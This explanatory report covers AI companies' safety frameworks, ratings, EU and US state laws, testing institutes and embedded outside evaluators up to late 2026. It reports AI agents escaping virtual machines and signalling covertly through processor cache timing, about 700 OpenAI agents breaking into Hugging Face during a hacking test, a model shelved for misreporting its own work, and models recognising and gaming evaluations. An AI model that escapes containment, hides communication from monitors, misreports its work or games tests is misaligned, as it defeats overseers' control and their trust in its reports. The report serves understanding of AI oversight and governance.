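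These are failures of alignment, the second of the two categories that Shevlane and colleagues had distinguished. GPT-6 Astra had more dangerous capabilities than earlier models, and OpenAI released it with restrictions. The company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model tended to behave. By September, OpenAI also required Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before more of its own employees could use them.

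Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, saying the model would not have been good for users. His explanation is plausible, since few customers want software that misreports its own work. OpenAI also hoped to train the same underlying model further, so it had not lost its investment.

Still, by shelving the model, OpenAI gave up a chance to catch up with Anthropic, which Mowshowitz judged to have the best model at the time. Such a sacrifice would normally be strong evidence that a company follows a norm, but ordinary quality control was also a reason to shelve the model, so it is impossible to know how much each contributed. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, cited the decision as an example of slowing down to meet the company's safety standards.

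### Who has a framework, and what the ratings are worth

METR lists the companies that have published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A December 2025 version names six organisations that had accepted the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework ten months after the deadline: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

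Mistral and Zhipu both publish the weights of their models, so they have a particular need to find dangers before release.

Frameworks also differ in what they cover. METR found common elements, such as plans to test models during training and before and after deployment, but also large differences. Nvidia and Cohere emphasised the risks of particular uses and did not focus only on catastrophe. xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical test scores, unlike most of the others. Companies that signed the same commitment in Seoul could therefore still stop at different points.

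The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) goes further and grades companies on quality. The summer 2026 edition gave these results:

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- | F | D- | F |
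| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul are still the top three. Of the eight companies also graded in the previous edition, four companies' overall grades fell and only Meta's rose. The Future of Life Institute put OpenAI first on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers.

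Outside experts award the grades, but the institute that convenes them has a stake in the results. It campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, and low grades support its case for stricter rules. The grades also combine many different things, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they do not certify how safely any particular model performs. The companies' ranking is probably more informative than the gap between a C and a D, which depends on what the institute thinks a company should do.

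METR, too, has a stake in the policies it compares, because it helped invent them. It takes no payment for assessing risks, but companies it reviews, including Anthropic and OpenAI, give it access to their models. Its list of companies without frameworks is still harder to dispute than a grade, since anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

Publishing a framework does not prove that a company follows it. Outsiders depend largely on system cards, which are most useful when published with the model. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, but published the model card only weeks later, too late for anyone who found a problem in it to influence the release. OpenAI published its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra on the day of release, which still gave outsiders no time to object beforehand. Shevlane and colleagues had proposed that developers share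 their risk assessments for criticism before deployment.

### The pledge to pause

The promise to stop development has proved the weakest part of these policies. Anthropic had said it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its policy that took effect in February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

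The reason was competition. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the less careful ones set the pace of development, and the world may be no safer. Bostrom had described the same problem in 2017.

ARC Evals had also anticipated this in its 2023 proposal, which allowed a company to continue if the risks from its rivals' progress were unacceptably high, but only after it had exhausted other remedies, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. No company wants to make such an admission, so this condition discourages companies from using the exception. Without it, a pledge that lapses in a close race offers little protection, because that is when a company will be most tempted to neglect safety.

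Anthropic's new policy added regular public risk reports, and METR reviewed part of the February 2026 report. These reports can inform outsiders about a danger and put some pressure on the company, but they don't commit anyone to stop.

Reviewers for the AI Safety Index said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). OpenAI nevertheless paused some of its training in August and September 2026, so a company can act more cautiously even as its written commitments weaken, at least after a serious accident.

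### Who sets the thresholds

Companies can change the limits they set for themselves. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk and chose to address it through rules on how people use its products. It placed autonomous replication in a lower category for research, without yet setting a threshold for it. Shevlane and colleagues had listed both abilities as dangerous, and ARC Evals had used replication as one of its two main examples.

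OpenAI says it tracks a risk only if that risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. These criteria are a sensible way to set priorities, but they exclude harms that build up slowly and can be reversed, and OpenAI itself decides which risks qualify.

In August 2026, as Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI said it was making its safeguards tougher. Changing a limit just as a model reaches it invites suspicion, even if the new limit is stricter, though companies do need to update such policies as they learn from experience.

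The Michael Dukakis Institute, which promotes its own registry of AI capabilities, praised OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest, but objected that OpenAI sets the Critical threshold, defines the scale and does the assessment. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Critical matches the levels other companies use.

Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Shared limits would be harder for one company to change on its own, though the three could still agree to relax them together. Governments have also begun to turn parts of these policies into legal duties. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that matches its practices to California law and the European Union's code of practice.

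### Making the case for safety

A framework built on thresholds lets a company continue until a test detects something dangerous, which may be too late if the tests are poor. A safety case reverses the burden of proof by requiring the company to explain why a system is safe enough before going ahead.

Engineers developed safety cases in older industries where failures can kill people, long before catastrophic-risk advocates helped bring the method into discussions of AI. Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York note these origins in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and they think researchers need to reconsider the foundations of the method as applied to AI.

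*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and presented safety cases as one way to do this. The paper included training and adding safeguards in development, so developers would be expected to start explaining well before the public could use a model.

A company that wants to train a model to be good at hacking might claim that the model will not damage anyone else's computers during training. It could support that claim with three smaller ones: the model has no route to the internet, monitors will detect any attempt to find one, and the model is unlikely to try. Each needs its own evidence, such as attempts to break out, tests of the monitors, and alignment evaluations. A critic can challenge any one of the three and check whether the other two are enough to support the conclusion.

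OpenAI's experience shows how hard this evidence is to provide. The company paused frontier training in September 2026 and resumed on 1 October without live internet access. It then used its own models to attack the new barriers. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the models found ways to escape the virtual machines (simulated computers that isolate a program from the real one). They also found a way to send each other messages by changing data in a processor's short-term memory and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI fixed the flaws and added new checks. For a safety case, the company would also have to explain why it thinks no similar flaws remain.

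Anthropic has published outlines of safety cases, using the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of the term. It warned that a full safety case could run to hundreds of pages and that a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably out of reach. A more realistic aim would be to show that the probability of a catastrophe is below some limit. Even this is hard to do convincingly, because there are no records of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how often a safeguard fails.

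In September 2026 OpenAI described the documentation it wanted before going ahead with frontier training. Ideally, this would meet the standard of a safety case, but the company called that standard an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it could not yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It therefore did not make a full safety case a condition of training. The practical steps included asking staff to imagine how a project might fail, recording disagreements, and getting approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

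Mowshowitz thought that carrying out the whole list would be a great improvement, but doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One worry was that the process depends on listing risks in advance, and a very capable model might do something not anticipated. He also wanted OpenAI to count it as an incident whenever a model attempted something forbidden, even if a safeguard stopped it. Otherwise, an effective safeguard could hide a model's attempts to escape.

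By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before release. Its own Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Companies in nuclear power and aviation also have to satisfy a regulator.

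## Government testing, the international report and legal duties

In early 2023 AI developers had no such regulator, and governments had almost nobody who could test an advanced model for dangerous abilities. Since then Britain and the United States have set up testing institutes. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that require the largest developers to assess the risk of large-scale harm.

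### The Bletchley summit and the testing institutes

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. The declaration bound nobody to act, but at the summit Britain turned a temporary taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of its own. The governments also commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Its chair was Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks. (His brother Samy co-wrote the account of NeurIPS's 2021 ethics review.)

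The two institutes are now called UK AISI and CAISI. UK AISI tests whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, whether they can act on their own for long periods, and whether users can get round their safeguards. Developers often give it access to models before release. In late 2024, for example, it and the American institute published joint results on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It also gives away its testing software so that others can run similar tests.

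In December 2025 UK AISI reviewed its first two years of testing. Its staff had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had tried, but doing so was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time an expert needed to break the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. A developer might not have published that its own product's safeguards could be broken. But UK AISI relies on companies to give it access to their systems, and it cannot block a release.

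The best evidence of the advocates' influence on these bodies comes from their staff. Four of the 21 people who wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* in May 2023 soon took up public roles in the same field:

- Yoshua Bengio chaired the international report and part of the drafting of the EU's code of practice.
- Jade Leung, who had moved from Oxford to OpenAI, became chief technology officer of the British institute.
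- Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024.
- Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI became a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code.

Within about 18 months, these four held posts that let them help design or require the tests the paper had recommended. The British institute's main subjects also resemble the paper's list of dangerous abilities. However, hardly anyone outside this network had tested models, so a government that wanted to do so had few people to choose from. ChatGPT had also made AI a political subject, and the heads of AI companies were themselves warning ministers about it. The advocates' influence is therefore clearer in what the institutes test than in the decision to create them.

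### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's group published an interim report in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with advisers from about 30 countries and several international organisations. One of its two lead writers, Carina Prunkl, had helped write the Oxford guide to NeurIPS impact statements.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* says that testing before release has become harder, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and sometimes exploit loopholes in the tests. Test results also poorly predict what happens once people use the model. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release. Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 about models recognising tests, and Bengio's group now treats this as a problem that testers already have.

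The report counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but it found that most risk management was still voluntary. It makes no policy recommendations, but it describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, they may impose unnecessary measures, and if they wait for strong evidence, they may act too late. Supporters and opponents of restricting open-weight models had argued over the same problem.

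### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties are broad, so the European Commission arranged for a code of practice to explain how companies could meet them.

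Independent experts chaired the drafting, and about a thousand people took part. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna led the group on risk assessment. Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, and one of his vice-chairs was Nitarshan Rajkumar, a Cambridge researcher who had helped set up the British institute. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who had moved to Stanford, led the group on companies' internal governance, with Anderljung as a vice-chair. The final code appeared in July 2025.

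Its safety and security chapter takes a developer through these steps:

1. Write a framework that says when the company will assess its models and how much risk it will accept.
2. Identify the systemic risks. The developer must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.
3. Analyse each risk, using tests of the model and estimates of how likely and how severe the harm would be. Outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified.
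4. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a margin for error. If it is not, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back.
5. Send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, normally before the model goes on the market.
6. Keep watching the model after release and report serious incidents, within two to 15 days depending on the harm.

The fourth and fifth steps come close to a safety case, since the developer has to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer still decides whether it is acceptable, but the AI Office can challenge its reasons.

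The chapter also requires companies to decide who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. A company must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power.

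Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply to everyone. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Mistral had not published a safety framework under the Seoul commitments, but by signing it agreed to write one.

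### Enforcement since August 2026

Developers had to follow the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not punish violations until a year later. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

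The AI Office sent its first formal questions that month. Mätzler, who represents AI companies in such matters, gives the date as 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One went to some of the most advanced developers and asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

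The European Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which their models had escaped containment, including whether it had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. A panel of 60 scientists, appointed in June to advise on enforcement, contributed some of the questions, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

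*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was CSER's first executive director and co-wrote the 2018 report on malicious use. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* lists Brundage, Bengio and Anderljung among the other members. Ó hÉigeartaigh's appointment is the clearest link between CSER's former leadership and a body that helps to enforce rules on risk assessment. But it came five years after CSER claimed, in 2021, to have changed international norms, so it cannot support that claim as CSER made it. The panel also has many members from other fields, and it only advises.

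By early December 2026, the Commission was not known to have fined a developer under these rules. Uuk's newsletter, published by the Future of Life Institute, describes an open letter to EU leaders from three advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They wanted the Commission to be ready to move from questions to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the strictest duties depended on what companies declared about themselves, such as how much computing power they had used.

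### From California's veto to three state laws

In the United States, the states acted first. California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. One of the bill's sponsors was the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit known for a 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write a safety protocol before training, to be able to shut a model down, and to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It would also have required yearly independent audits from 2026.

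Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of academics for advice. One of the group's three leaders, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill.

The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, third-party assessments, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. Its authors included Rishi Bommasani, who had co-led the paper on the marginal risk of open models, and Deborah Raji, who had helped run ethics review at NeurIPS. Neither came from a catastrophic-risk centre. Most of the academics whose work formed the basis for California's next bill had not supported SB 1047, and some had criticised the advocates.

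Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It omitted the vetoed bill's shutdown requirement and relied mostly on disclosure. An analysis for the California Assembly shows that a committee had added a requirement for annual audits to carry out the group's recommendation on third-party assessment. The audits would have started only in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The legislature removed the requirement before the final vote.

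New York passed its RAISE Act in 2025 and amended it the next year to bring it closer to California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

The law firms Davis Wright Tremaine (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) and Wilson Sonsini both found that the three states' laws follow nearly the same template. Most duties apply to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

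| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess | Four named systemic risks and any others the company finds | Catastrophic risks, including from use inside the company | As in California | As in California, with a yearly independent audit of compliance |
| Publish | Summary of training data; summaries of safety documents where needed | Safety framework; a report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit |
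| Submit | Framework, model reports and serious incidents | Incidents within 15 days; regular summaries of internal risks | Incidents within 72 hours; regular summaries of internal risks; ownership statement | As in New York, plus the redacted audit |
| Start | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in New York |

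A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million under European law, but no more than $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

Illinois's main addition is an independent audit, required from 2028. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The auditor must say whether the company substantially complied with the law, describe any important departures and assess its internal controls, a term the law does not define. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days, but it has some discretion over what to redact to protect trade secrets or security (DLA Piper, 2026). California has since passed its own laws on AI auditing.

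### Tracing the wording

The audit rules in Illinois's SB 315 clearly derive from California's SB 1047, which catastrophic-risk campaigners had sponsored. SB 1047 would have required a developer to "annually retain a third-party auditor to perform an independent audit" and to keep the unredacted report for as long as the model was available, plus five years. SB 315 contains the same yearly duty and the same unusual retention period, in nearly the same wording. It became law less than two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

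The idea of a published framework goes back to ARC Evals' 2023 proposal and the company policies that followed it. The state laws now require a "frontier AI framework" that covers risk thresholds, reviews before deployment, security for model weights and responses to incidents. These requirements closely match the earlier proposal and policies, and nobody used this type of document for AI before the advocates and companies developed it. Legislators could have taken the idea from either the researchers or the companies, since by then both were describing the same thing.

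All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading human control. These categories closely follow the abilities that Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test for, but the states' threshold of harm is far lower than the tens of thousands of deaths in their paper.

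In Europe, the Code's four risk responsibilities resemble the "three lines of defence", a corporate risk management model that separates the people who take risks from those who monitor them and those who audit both. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI had proposed applying the model to AI companies, and his colleague Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group that drafted this part of the Code. The drafters could plausibly have taken the model from Schuett's paper, but they could also have found it elsewhere, since banks and other companies had used it for years and the Commission's report relates the measures to established practice in other safety-critical industries.

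Accidents explain these legal duties less well than they explain the changes at OpenAI. Pritzker signed SB 315 five days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, and the other laws and the code are older. The attack therefore cannot have caused the duties, though it may well have influenced what the Commission asked in the autumn. Fear of stricter rules is a better alternative explanation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and a company that already publishes a framework has good reason to prefer a law based on frameworks to one that makes it liable for harm.

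### Objections to the laws

The most common complaint is about cost. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, who worries that a patchwork of state laws could disrupt innovation at a critical time. This is a serious point for AI in general, because states also have different rules on employment, chatbots and privacy. It is weaker for these three laws, which share most of their definitions and exempt companies with revenue below $500 million from the main duties. The audits could still be a problem, because California's committee thought the auditing industry would need until 2030 to grow and Illinois has given it until 2028.

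The laws partly write down what companies already do, and some people say they do nothing more. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a developer in Illinois can meet some of the disclosure duties with an ordinary system card. But the laws also cover companies that never wanted a framework, and they make false statements about catastrophic risk punishable. The European code also did more than copy the companies. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its own framework in April 2025. Three months later the code made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess, and OpenAI still signed it.

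The state laws let companies weaken their own promises. Under SB 53, a developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic could therefore have dropped its pledge to pause without breaking the law, as long as it did so openly.

Akerman, another law firm, argued that California and New York had no clear way to check whether a company was following its framework. Audits are meant to solve this. Cooley (2026) says they require companies to demonstrate that their processes work, not just document how they manage risk. But an Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company follows the law and its own plan, so a company with lenient thresholds could pass a rigorous audit.

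The objection that the tests are weak is harder to answer. If models can detect tests and the results predict real harm poorly, as Bengio's group found, a company can do everything the law requires and still miss a dangerous ability. Supporters can reply that incident reports, whistleblowers and security for model weights do not depend on good tests, and that people need to see how the tests fail in order to improve them. This is a fair defence of disclosure, but a less convincing defence of step four in the European code, under which a company decides whether a risk is acceptable from measurements that may be unreliable.

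Newsom's objection to judging models by size is also stronger now. Anthropic, one of the world's leading developers, says that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below the states' threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. If the states count computation in the same way, their duties for frontier models do not cover those models. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it is more likely to include them.

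### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants one national AI policy, but the Senate rejected a broad ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. In December Trump signed an executive order against such laws, under which the Commerce Department was to withhold some broadband money from states whose rules it considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act, proposing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). By July the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's law in court, the law firm Wilson Sonsini noted, though it thought the audits in Illinois's law might make that law a more likely target.

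In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a more detailed plan. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that their 269-page draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. It also adopted almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as the states, required companies to publish frameworks, and called for independent audits every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft was stricter in several respects than the laws it would have replaced, although its audit and transparency rules would also have expired after three years. A safety group still objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

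By then the main dispute in Congress was over who should regulate catastrophic risk and for how long. Obernolte and Trahan disagreed with many state legislators on this, but not on whether large developers should have to assess the risk. The White House still preferred voluntary agreements, such as the one six technology companies signed in September.

The November 2026 midterm elections weakened the case for a broad override of state laws by giving Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, which she had written with Obernolte, and might proceed without him. The new version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. It would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build new models with little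 human involvement, which none of the three states specifically requires.

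## Outside evaluators and the incidents of 2026

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028, and that Obernolte and Trahan proposed for the whole country, are an old idea among researchers on catastrophic risk. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the report on verifiable claims that OpenAI led in 2020, started from the problem that outsiders could not check what AI companies said about their systems. Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and co-authors including Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER recommended a task force to study how third parties could audit AI systems and who should pay them. They also wanted developers to share information about accidents. Companies and evaluators were still arguing about access and payment in the autumn of 2026, after several accidents made the subject urgent.

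### What an auditor can learn

With black-box access, an auditor sends a model questions and reads the answers, as a customer would. This can prove that a model does something dangerous, but not that it never does. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 conversations. An auditor who tries 1,000 conversations has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the misbehaviour, but a service that handles a million conversations a day would see it about 100 times daily.

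*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued for two deeper kinds of access, white-box and outside-the-box. White-box access covers the model's weights and internal calculations. It lets an auditor work out which inputs are most likely to defeat the safeguards, instead of guessing, and retrain the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, the code, the company's own test results and its plans for using the model. An auditor needs this to find out, for example, whether the company trained the model to pass the tests.

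*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it produces concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves. It also works on any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper access. This recommendation is compatible with the other paper's explanation of why auditors should not stop at black-box access.

Brundage left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). Its January 2026 proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing*, defines four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system. They try several versions and settings through an interface and see a little private information, so they can draw only limited conclusions about the system.

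The second level takes months and covers the company's practices as well as its models. Auditors can see part of a model's inner workings, remove its safeguards, read unredacted safety documents and interview staff from several departments. They can then judge whether the company handles risk well in general. The highest level would involve continuous checks that work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors.

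Researchers who test models without an agreement with the developer risk losing their accounts or being sued if they break the terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers who test in good faith and follow the usual rules for reporting security flaws. A technical safe harbour would stop companies from closing these researchers' accounts. The most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies.

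### From Hugging Face to the White House

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face. METR's report of 26 August found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to find out how the test would score them.

OpenAI had let in two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI. They first had two days on site and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they warned had much worse judgement than human researchers. Greenblatt said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

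RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which retells a Reuters story, says that OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions had not changed.

Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had also got into the systems of outside organisations during its own security tests, and METR is investigating those cases too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Outside testing can cause accidents as well. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) reported that two external testing partners had found incidents in which its models went beyond the limits of a test. An evaluator who switches off a model's safeguards to measure its abilities needs to contain it as carefully as the developer would.

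On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its competitors did. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would make the same commitment and give evaluators "employee-like access".

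Amodei had reasons to act besides the accidents. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that researchers had left his company and spoken publicly about existential threats from AI. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, including one that would give companies time to fix problems before the findings were published.

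A week later, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord has no legal force and does not explain how the assessments should work.

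California went further by passing two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 began as a plan for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI developers, and AB 1405 as a plan for a public register of AI auditors with rules for their conduct. The attack on Hugging Face may have made the bills easier to pass, but legislators had introduced both in early 2025, before it happened.

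### The argument over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". But both companies were privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. Proposals included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

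Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that familiar evaluators controlled their own conclusions. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

Anthropic had softened its position by 15 October, when it announced its terms. Six METR employees now have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can redact narrow categories of information. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information.

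According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority and the bank cannot dismiss them.

### Evaluators in place by December 2026

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only signatories of the accord known to have put evaluators inside their offices.

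| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of Accenture | Model tests, including simulated attacks | Details of access and reporting still unsettled in October |
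| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI approves which staff it may talk to |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
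| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's role at Anthropic is closest to AVERI's second level. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project short enough for the first level, although Transluce's staff will see internal tests that an ordinary first-level auditor would not. OpenAI and Transluce hope to follow the project with about eight weeks of broader access in early 2027.

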